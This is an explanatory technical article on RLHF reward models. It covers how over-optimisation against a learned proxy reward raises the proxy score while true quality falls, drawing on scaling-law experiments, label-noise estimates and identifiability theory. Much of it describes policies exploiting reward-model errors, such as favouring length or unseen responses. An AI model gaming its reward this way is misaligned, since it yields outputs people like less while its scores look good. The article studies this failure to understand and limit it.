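# Regularised reward learning and reward over-optimisation under noisy, sparse human feedback

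## How a reward is learned from comparisons and what over-optimisation is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements when nobody can write the goal as a formula. People compare two outputs and pick the better one. A reward model, a function that scores each output, learns to give higher scores to the outputs people prefer. The AI system then learns to produce outputs that score well. Researchers first applied RLHF to control problems and later to language models, and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

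The reward model is the weak part of this arrangement. It is fitted to a small number of human judgements, some of them wrong, and the second system is trained to maximise its score even on outputs that no person has judged. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising but people like the results less, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. Regularised reward learning methods change how the reward model fits the judgements, either by adding a penalty that constrains the fitted function or by using a loss that reduces the influence of wrong labels. Such a method may limit over-optimisation, or it may only make the reward model more accurate on data like its training data. The outcome depends on whether the problem comes from wrong labels, missing comparisons, or how strongly the second system is optimised for a high score.

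### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the pipeline into three steps. First, a language model learns to follow instructions. Next, raters compare responses to the same prompt, and engineers fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The language model being trained in this last step is called the policy, and a frozen copy of its starting version is called the reference policy. The reward model is usually a language model too, with one small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the finished text into a single number.

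Raters supply choices, and the reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance if the rewards differ by 1, and an 88 per cent chance if they differ by 2. Since the formula uses only the difference, adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, and a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

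Fitting the model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For one comparison, let the margin m be the learned reward of the response labelled better minus that of the response labelled worse. The loss is then

loss = −log σ(m)

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2, and 2.13 at a margin of −2. Its gradient with respect to the margin m has size 1 − σ(m), and training raises the margin in proportion to it. The gradient is small once the model scores the preferred response well above the other, and approaches its maximum of 1 when the model scores it far below. A wrong label on an otherwise clear pair therefore produces close to the largest gradient a single comparison can. Lambert notes that most reward models have no regularisation beyond this loss, and that practitioners commonly make only one pass through the data to avoid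 overfitting.

### Maximising the score

If the policy simply chased the highest score, it could end up anywhere. Most RLHF implementations therefore charge it for moving away from the reference policy. The measure of movement is the KL divergence, which is the average, over responses y that the policy π writes to a prompt x, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π₀ is the reference policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The objective is to maximise

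E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the positive number β sets the price of movement. The best policy has a closed form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy on the right, which we call π′, is the optimum because the objective can be rewritten as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π′). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π′.

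The exponential applies to errors in the learned reward as well as to real differences in quality. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model overrates one of them by half a point. The optimal policy then produces the overrated answer 1.6 times as often as the other when β = 1, and 148 times as often when β = 0.1.

A simpler way to use a reward model involves no training at all. Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the reference policy has a formula of its own:

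KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The expression above follows from ranking responses by percentile, provided that scores do not tie. A single draw has density 1 at each percentile u, and the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of the latter density over the winners gives the expression. The result is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Each doubling of n adds roughly 0.7 nats, so best-of-n moves away from the reference policy slowly and needs increasingly many samples to move further.

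### Wrong labels and missing comparisons

Noise means that some recorded labels are wrong. Suppose ten raters all prefer answer A to answer B, but one clicks the wrong button, an error called a label flip. The recorded vote is then nine to one, and minimising the log loss gives a margin of log 9, about 2.2, which is smaller than the raters' real preferences would support. The margin still has the right sign, as it will whenever fewer than half the labels are flipped. More votes on the same pair make the estimate steadier, but they don't correct errors that follow a pattern. If tired raters habitually choose the longer text without reading it, adding more tired raters will still produce a reward that favours length.

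Feedback is sparse when raters have not compared some kinds of response. Suppose raters compare answers of 50 to 200 words, the longer answer is always better, and every label is correct. A reward that rises steadily with length fits these data perfectly, but it also gives a very high score to a 5,000-word answer, which no rater has seen. Collecting more votes on the same pairs would not change that score. The data lack coverage, meaning that the compared responses do not span the responses that the optimised policy will produce.

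It is hard to say how much noise real data contain. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look wrong given a trained classifier's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4 per cent of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6 per cent of HelpSteer and 6.1 per cent of UltraFeedback. It also flagged 39.0 per cent of HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, and 47.8 per cent of SHP, which takes its preferences from Reddit votes.

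The two high figures are best read as upper estimates of rater carelessness. A label is flagged when a classifier disagrees with it, but the classifier may be wrong. Pan and colleagues' method also scores responses one at a time. If the flagging did the same, a good response that lost to an excellent one could count as mislabelled even though the rater made no mistake.

Pairs with close scores also produce apparent labelling errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by a large reward model's scores, and 33.6 per cent of them went against the order of those scores. The simulation had no annotator mistakes, but many of the pairs were near ties. The Bradley–Terry loss already accounts for this kind of disagreement. Label flips beyond what it predicts need other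 treatment, such as losses that model the flip rate.

### The founding experiment

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would require them to judge a policy's outputs at every stage of training, for many reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier work on instruction following. They treated this model's score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. The score from each of these smaller models is a proxy reward. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold reward changed.

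The gold model always labelled the response with the higher gold score as better, so the training labels contained no noise. Over-optimisation still occurred. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, flattened and then fell. Flipped labels could not have caused this fall, and a method that only corrects flipped labels would have had none to correct.

The results followed two simple curves in d, the square root of the KL divergence. With a and b for the fitted constants, which differ between the two methods,

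best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

where R is the gold reward relative to the starting policy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The curve held, which makes it a real prediction and more than a good fit. The reinforcement-learning curve has a known flaw near the start, where its slope is infinite.

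The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2b·d, reaches zero, at d = a/(2b). The KL divergence there is a²/(4b²) and the gold reward is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 responses. The gain there is 1.25, and it falls to zero at twice that distance. Halving b would double the height of the peak and quadruple the KL divergence at which it occurs.

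Scores on single prompts are much less regular than the averages. One prompt in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was a passage about potholes, and the gold score rose again to 0.55.

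Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of reward model parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit all sizes, and only b shrank as the reward model grew. In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy gained less from the same reward model, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same.

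More comparisons also helped, though the trend in a and b was less clean than for model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues tested whether the models trained on small datasets had simply had too little training. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons to 0.655. Extra training on the same comparisons therefore barely helped, and most of the improvement came from adding new ones.

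Gao and colleagues also asked what kind of error could produce such curves. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed error, with both centred on zero. Then the gold reward to expect at a given proxy score is

proxy × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real, and the other half comes from selecting responses whose scores happen to err upwards. The true reward therefore still rises with the measured reward, but half as fast, so this kind of error cannot explain a fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Their example, like the one above, is a model that has learned to reward length. They interpret the constant a as reflecting the ordinary error and b as reflecting failures outside the training distribution,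 but they did not test this interpretation separately.

The same reading suggests that if developers stop k times on the way to distance d, and each time fit a new reward model to fresh comparisons of the policy's current outputs, the reinforcement-learning curve gains the term b · d · log k. The part of the loss attributed to a does not change. This calculation from the fitted curve assumes that a and b remain constant from round to round, and Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment.

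Gao and colleagues found that, for a given KL divergence, a stronger KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward but not a higher gold reward. All the runs followed the same gold reward curve, and the penalty only stopped them sooner, as ending the training early would have done. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings, and they set the penalty to zero for most of their runs. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence but requires more training steps. He gives no measurement to support this, so the controlled comparison by Gao and colleagues is stronger evidence, though it covers only one training algorithm with mostly default settings.

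KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and it began to over-optimise at a larger KL divergence. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. A KL limit that proved safe for one method is therefore weak evidence of what is safe for the other.

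### What later work confirmed and revised

The same pattern appears in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) used the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, in place of the gold reward. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as that curve, so the rise and later fall in win rate are better established than the exact formula. Rafailov and colleagues also found that correcting the training objective for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

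Gao and colleagues had left the role of the number of comparisons without a formula, and Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their theory the gain that anyone can get from M comparisons and a KL budget of K grows like

√(min(log M, K))

Suppose the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. An inequality from information theory limits the gain of a policy with budget K to K/t + t·s²/2 for every positive number t. Choosing the t that minimises this bound gives s·√(2K), which explains the square root that Gao and colleagues saw. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so a method can do no better than find the best response among those 2M. The highest of 2M normal draws lies roughly s·√(2 log 2M) above the average.

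The second limit comes from coverage and is the same whether the labels are perfect or noisy. In their proof, Aouad and colleagues compare each response in a chosen set with all the others and rank the responses by their share of wins. As the set grows, the noise in the labels averages out and the reward lost to it tends to zero, but the responses outside the set remain unknown.

The experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. The gold reward at the best n closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Log M fit essentially as well (0.990), while √M (0.803) and M (0.571) fit worse. With Bradley–Terry noise, where a third of the labels contradicted the gold order, the gold reward still followed √(log M), but R² fell slightly, to between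 0.947 and 0.963.

The predicted progress is slow under either formula. When the number of comparisons M rises 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) grows by 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their peaks are somewhat optimistic because they chose the best n using the gold reward, which no developer can see outside an experiment.

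The proxy in their proof is the posterior mean, so each response gets its expected gold reward given the comparisons, and a response that no one has compared gets the average. Under such a proxy, the expected gold reward of any policy equals its expected proxy reward. Maximising the proxy harder can then stop raising expected gold reward, but it cannot lower it. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires a reward model that departs from the posterior mean, for instance by giving unfamiliar responses high scores when the data justify only an average one. Changing how the reward is fitted could in principle reduce such errors, but real reward models do not compute posterior means, so the proof does not show whether any practical penalty would help.

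### Limits of the measurement

In all of these experiments, the gold reward is a model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second gap, between the gold labels and what people want, which their design cannot measure. Their proxy and gold models also shared an architecture, and they mention correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not carry over to human raters. If the proxy and gold models make the same mistakes, a policy can exploit them without lowering the gold reward, which will then overstate the quality of the outputs.

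There is less evidence from tests closer to human judgement. Lambert reproduces a 2022 test in which researchers at Anthropic split preference data into halves, fitted a reward model to each, and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. The test used no synthetic gold model, but two reward models trained on preferences from the same sort of raters can still share the same errors.

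Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, but this is a doubtful guide to what happens under optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss were equally robust, regardless of how they reached that loss, but their models all learned in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some language models to judge pairs of stories immediately and others to reason first. They then used each judge to train a policy on fresh pairs of the policy's own stories. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but they produced worse policies in seven of eight matched settings, according to a gold judge with 32 billion parameters.

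A developer who checks only a judge's held-out accuracy can miss a decline in the policy that learns from it. In one case, training raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0 to 83.2 per cent. The policy that learned from the trained judge rose to a gold rating of 803 on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players, then fell to 501 by step 460. The policy that learned from the untrained judge was rated 542 at the same step.

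The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning judges differed from the others in training method as well as format. The gold judge, trained on data based on Reddit votes, agreed with those votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but nobody checked whether it agreed with people on the stories that the policies wrote. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

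## Reward learning as an inverse problem

An inverse problem involves inferring causes from their effects, such as working out an object's shape from its shadow. Fitting a reward model is an inverse problem because it infers an unknown reward from raters' known choices. The corresponding forward problem is to predict raters' choices from a known reward, which the Bradley–Terry formula does.

In the early twentieth century, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard defined a well-posed problem as one whose solution exists, is unique, and is stable, meaning that a small change in the data causes only a small change in the solution. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Reward learning can fail all three, because conflicting preferences can leave no reward that fits, missing comparisons can leave many that fit equally well, and when data are sparse, changing a few votes can change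 the fitted reward substantially.

### Existence

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference r(A) − r(B) equals the log-odds of preferring A to B, which is the logarithm of the share of votes for A divided by the share for B. Around a closed loop of comparisons, the differences must cancel:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C, and 70 per cent prefer C to A. Each preference has log-odds of 0.85, and the three add up to 2.54. Reward differences around a cycle must add up to zero, so no reward reproduces these preferences. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.611 for a model free to predict 70 per cent on each pair, and collecting more votes cannot close that gap.

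Careful raters can produce such a cycle. Suppose a third of them rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Every rater is consistent and every label is correct, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

A finite minimiser also fails to exist when raters agree completely. If every vote favours A over B, the loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as the reward margin m grows. The same happens when a group of responses has beaten some outside responses and never lost to any, because raising the whole group's rewards together always lowers the loss. Preference datasets often hold a single vote per pair, which is necessarily unanimous, so a flexible enough model can lower its loss indefinitely by widening the margins. Stopping after one pass through the data, the common practice that Lambert describes, keeps the rewards finite.

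### Uniqueness

Suppose raters judge four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, but only in the pairs A–B and B–C. Of many votes, 73 per cent favour A over B and 73 per cent favour B over C, so both margins are 1. The rewards that fit these votes exactly are

(r(A), r(B), r(C), r(D)) = (2, 1, 0, 0) + s · (1, 1, 1, 1) + t · (0, 0, 0, 1)

where s and t can be any numbers. Changing s shifts all four rewards together. The shift is harmless when a policy is trained on this prompt, because it multiplies every term of the optimal policy by exp(s/β), and the constant Z(x) cancels that factor.

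Changing t changes only D's reward, but this affects the optimal policy. Suppose the gold rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the reference policy produces each response a quarter of the time, and β = 1. The optimal policy then depends on t as follows.

| Learned reward of D | Probability of D | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.06% | 1.57 |
| 0 | 8.3% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 93.0% | 0.11 |

All three versions fit the votes equally well and would be equally accurate on new votes about A, B and C. The reference policy has an expected gold reward of 0.75. With D's learned reward at 5, optimisation makes the policy much worse than at the start, even though no rater made a mistake.

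In general, the comparisons form a graph with a point for each response and a line for each compared pair. A connected component consists of all the points that can be reached from one another along the lines. If two rewards predict the same margins, their difference has the same value at both ends of every line, so it is constant within each component but can vary between components. The number of undetermined directions therefore equals the number of components, which is two in this example, {A, B, C} and {D}. One of these directions is the common shift, and each component beyond the first adds a harmful one.

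A similar count shows how easily conflict goes undetected in sparse data. Each independent loop of comparisons imposes a condition like the one above, and the number of these loops is the number of comparisons minus the number of responses plus the number of components. Here that is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so a reward can perfectly fit any votes on A–B and B–C, provided neither pair's votes are unanimous, even if the raters clicked at random. A perfect fit to such data is therefore no evidence that the reward describes the raters.

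In a language-model dataset, raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own harmless shift. Nearly all possible responses to a prompt are in D's position. A real reward model still scores them because it uses the same parameters for every response. Suppose the learned reward is a · length + b · detail, and in every compared pair one response exceeds the other by equal amounts of length and detail. The votes then determine only the sum a + b. Setting (a, b) to (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2) fits the votes equally well, but gives a response with 5 units of length and no detail a reward of 5, 0 or 15, respectively. The values that training produces depend on the architecture, the starting parameters and any penalty, none of which carries information about what the raters want.

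### Stability

Adding a comparison between C and D connects the graph and leaves only the common shift undetermined, but the new comparison may still constrain the rewards only weakly. If ten raters vote on it, a five–five split gives a margin of 0, six–four gives 0.41, nine–one gives 2.2 and ten–nil gives an infinite margin. One changed vote can therefore move D's fitted reward from 2.2 below C's to arbitrarily far below it. If only one rater votes, D's fitted reward diverges to plus or minus infinity, depending on that vote.

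The weak link between C and D affects every response on the far side of it. Suppose D belongs to a cluster of 50 responses that raters have compared with one another thousands of times. Their relative rewards are then precise, but an error on C–D shifts all 50 together. With ten votes split about evenly, that error has a standard deviation of roughly 0.63. More votes within either cluster don't reduce it, because only the C–D votes compare the two clusters. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.06 takes about a thousand votes on C–D, or new comparisons between other pairs of responses across the clusters.

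The standard term for this case is ill-conditioned. De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues (2005) explain in *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem* that a linear problem with finitely many unknowns and a unique solution is always stable in the strict sense. The effect of a small change in the data is bounded, but the bound can be so large that the solution is useless without regularisation. With infinitely many unknowns, there may be no bound. For example, if the forward map divides the k-th component of the cause by k, recovering that component multiplies its noise by k, which grows without limit.

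This sensitivity limits what a statistical guarantee can establish. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features, inferred from n expert demonstrations. The squared error in the weights falls at the fast rate of 1/n, and the result does not require the expert to visit every state. But the error in each direction is scaled by the curvature of the loss there, which reflects how well the data identify that direction, so errors along nearly flat directions count very little and errors along completely flat ones do not count at all. A comparable guarantee for the four responses would hold even if the learner learned nothing about D.

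### Which ambiguities matter

The uniqueness problem first arose in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes every policy optimal. To avoid such answers, they proposed choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from inferior ones, which a linear program can find efficiently. This rule is a sensible convention, but the observed behaviour fits the rejected rewards just as well.

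*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when ambiguity in the reward is harmless. A data source is sufficient for a use if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result in that use. The common shift is harmless when a developer trains a policy prompt by prompt, but it can change the result when the developer keeps every answer that scores above 3, whatever the prompt, because scores are comparable only within a prompt.

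Skalse and colleagues also found that noisy choices can carry more information than perfect ones. If raters err as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, how often they disagree reveals the size of the difference between two rewards. Raters who never err reveal only the order. For example, if they always prefer A to B and B to C, the rewards could be 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. This difference matters if a policy must choose between B and an action that yields A or C with equal chances. That action is worth 5 on average, so B is better under the first set of rewards and worse under the second.

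The scale of the reward raises the same issue in RLHF. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy has the highest expected reward, but it has the same effect as halving β in the KL-penalised objective. Noise-free comparisons leave this scale undetermined because they show only which response has the higher reward. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment labelled pairs without noise, so the fitting procedure, not the labels, determined how strongly their proxies preferred one response over another.

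In tasks with many steps, comparisons of whole sequences leave another freedom. Let Φ be any function of the state, γ the discount applied to later rewards, and replace the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by

R′ = R + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole sequence, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If Φ has the same value at every starting state, the totals of all sequences shift by the same amount, so comparisons between them don't change. Adding these terms, which is called potential shaping, also preserves the optimal policy. Comparisons of complete answers can therefore show how good an answer is in total without showing which of its sentences earned the reward.

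Using a learned reward in a new environment is riskier. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the data show only that its average reward is 0. A reward of 0 for both states fits the data as well as 100 for X and −100 for Y. If the action always leads to X after deployment, its average reward is 0 under the first assignment and 100 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for data with this ambiguity, the learned reward can take any average value wherever the transition probabilities have changed. Their proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to.

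These theorems assume unlimited data. Those about comparisons also assume that raters judge every possible pair many times and make errors of exactly the assumed form. D's problem cannot arise under those conditions. The theorems therefore give an upper limit on what can be learned from comparisons. Less can be learned from a real dataset, but the theorems do not quantify the difference.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

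Some methods respond to non-uniqueness by selecting one reward from the set. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, assume an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, with λ as the weight of the bonus. If π*(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour are exactly

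R(s, a) = f(s) + λ · log π*(a|s) − γ · E[f(s′)]

where f can be any function of the state with a finite mean square, and the expectation covers the next state s′. A least-squares criterion then picks a single member of this family, with the average taken over the states and actions that the expert visits. Belomestny and colleagues are clear that this step selects a representative and leaves the underlying ambiguity in place.

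When each task has a single step, as when a language model's whole answer to a prompt counts as one action, the last term disappears and the reward is unique up to the shift f(s), which does not affect the policy. The reward is still unstable for rare actions because it depends on the logarithm of their probability. An answer that never appears in 1,000 demonstrations might have a probability of one in 2,000 or one in 2 million, and the corresponding rewards differ by 6.9λ.

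*Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, 2019) recovers a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single reward, and describes the new problem as well-posed. A distribution can represent the uncertainty about D, but a developer who wants to train a policy must still decide how to act on it. The reported test was in a small grid world.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, skip the choice of a reward and choose the action directly. They collect all the rewards that fit the data into a feasible set, and then pick the option whose loss is smallest under the least favourable reward in that set:

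minimise over x: max over r in the feasible set of Loss(r, x)

When the aim is to find a good policy, the loss is regret, the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the chosen one. In the example with four responses and no KL penalty, suppose outside knowledge puts D's reward between −3 and 5. Always producing A has a worst-case regret of 3, which occurs if D is worth 5, while always producing D has a worst-case regret of 5. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret produces A five eighths of the time and D three eighths, and its regret is at most 1.875.

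More than a third of the time, therefore, the minimax policy produces a response that no rater has compared with any other. A pessimistic policy, which maximises worst-case reward, would always produce A. Both rules guard against the worst case, but a missed opportunity counts as a loss only when the measure is regret.

Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case loss, 1.875 in this example, the uninformativeness of the data for that use. If outside knowledge put D's reward between −3 and 1, the uninformativeness would be zero, because A would be the best response for any value in that range and the developer would not need to know D's exact reward. The measure extends the yes-or-no test of Skalse and colleagues by quantifying the possible loss. It also depends on the bounds placed on rewards. Lazzati and Metelli restrict rewards to the range from 0 to 1, and without some such limit,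 D's possible reward, and hence the worst-case regret, would have no upper limit.

If the aim is to output a reward, the minimax choice is the centre of the feasible set, the point whose greatest distance to any member is smallest. This centre can lie outside the set, as the midpoint of a set of two points does, so the minimax reward may contradict the data. The approach also relies on correct feedback, because one flipped label, treated as a firm constraint, can exclude the true reward from the set. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm only estimates how much better one policy is than another.

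### Values and biases

Every result so far assumes that the learner knows how rewards turn into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The learner has to recover both from the behaviour alone.

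For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. The usual defence against this kind of result is to prefer simple explanations, which is itself a form of regularisation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward, and they exhibit three absurd explanations that are nearly as short as any explanation can be:

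- The person's reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always produces the observed behaviour.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they did and 0 for anything else, and chooses the best immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they did and 0 for anything else, and chooses the worst immediate reward.

The absurd explanations are almost as short as the simplest explanation of the observed behaviour. Applying the simplest explanation's planner to its reward generates the behaviour, so a program for the behaviour needs only slightly more code than that explanation. Each absurd explanation then adds only a few lines to this program. For a similar reason, reversing the signs of both reward and planner changes the length very little, so a person who competently pursues what they value and one who reliably pursues the opposite of what they value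 have explanations of about the same length.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to include the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and change their own minds about it. This part of the argument is qualitative and they label it a conjecture, but the sign reversal does not depend on it.

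The result also depends on the programming language. A contrived language could encode the true explanation in a single symbol, so the theorem covers only languages in which a few basic operations are short to write. Most general-purpose languages plausibly qualify, though there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language.

People infer one another's wishes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do so because they share assumptions about what sensible behaviour looks like, called normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. Earlier researchers had specified the form of a particular bias, such as a tendency to overvalue the near future, and then inferred it together with preferences. These successes are compatible with the theorem, which rules out learning when simplicity is the only assumption but does not rule it out when modest assumptions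 are added.

The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption of this kind, under which raters tend to choose the response with the higher reward. If we instead assume that they tend to choose the response with the lower reward, −r predicts every vote exactly as well as r did under the original assumption. A quadratic penalty is also the same for both, because squaring removes the sign.

Few developers would get the sign wrong, but milder versions of the problem occur in practice. Suppose the log-odds of a vote equal the difference in quality plus b times the difference in length, where b measures a bias that raters would reject on reflection. The votes determine only the sum of these two terms, so a model that attributes the effect of length to quality fits as well as one that attributes it to bias, however many votes raters cast and however widely the responses vary. Separating quality from bias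 requires different evidence, such as votes from people who had time to read both texts carefully.

### Supervised learning as an inverse problem

Learning from data other than comparisons can also be ill-posed. De Vito and colleagues showed that ordinary supervised learning, which fits a function to examples with numerical labels, is an inverse problem too. Star ratings of single responses would be such labels. The unknown is a function f from a chosen space of functions, and the exact data are the average label at every possible input. The forward map takes f to its values across the distribution of inputs.

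De Vito and colleagues treat a learner's finite sample of inputs and noisy labels as a source of noise in both the data and the forward map. The forward map is noisy because the sample gives the function's values at only some inputs. In their account, having few examples is a form of noise even if every label is exact. With ℓ examples, both noise levels shrink like 1/√ℓ.

Least squares with a quadratic penalty, a standard learning method, is the same calculation as Tikhonov regularisation, a standard remedy for ill-posed problems. De Vito and colleagues bound its error by two terms. The first grows with the noise and is of order 1/(λ√ℓ), where λ is now the strength of the penalty and ℓ is the number of examples. The second measures the distortion the penalty causes and vanishes as λ falls to zero. If λ shrinks like ℓ^(−1/4), so does the noise term, and halving that term takes 16 times as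 many examples. The distortion can shrink arbitrarily slowly unless the true function is known to be smooth in a suitable sense.

Two conditions limit how far this theory applies to reward learning. It covers only squared error, not the log loss used for comparisons, and De Vito and colleagues leave other losses as an open problem. They also assume that every region of the input space has some chance of appearing in the sample, which guarantees a unique solution within the chosen space. For reward learning, this would mean that raters eventually see every kind of response, so the assumption excludes D.

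### Average error and the largest error

Inverse-problem theory and learning theory measure success differently. Inverse-problem theory traditionally asks for a small reconstruction error, the distance between the recovered function and the true one in the norm of the function space. In the spaces that De Vito and colleagues use, this distance limits the error at every single input:

|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ κ · ‖f − f*‖

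where f* is the true function and κ is a constant of the space. A small enough reconstruction error would therefore protect a reward model at whatever response a policy ended up producing. Learning theory settles for a weaker quantity, the squared error averaged over the distribution that supplied the training inputs. For prediction this is reasonable, because new inputs come from the same distribution and large errors on rare ones seldom matter.

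A proxy reward with a small average error under the reference policy can still lead to bad responses when a policy is optimised against it. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy. The proxy correctly gives 999 of them a reward of 0, but gives the last a reward of 5 when its gold reward is −5. The mean squared error is only 0.1, and comparing two randomly chosen responses would almost never reveal the mistake. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces the bad response 13 per cent of the time, and the expected gold reward is −0.65. Lowering β to 0.5 with the same reward model raises that share to 96 per cent and reduces the expected gold reward to −4.8.

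If a kind of bad response is absent from the training data, the reward model's error on it does not count towards the average error. A bound on the average error holds for the optimised policy only if the policy cannot make any response much more likely than it was in the training distribution, but optimisation is meant to make high-scoring responses more likely.

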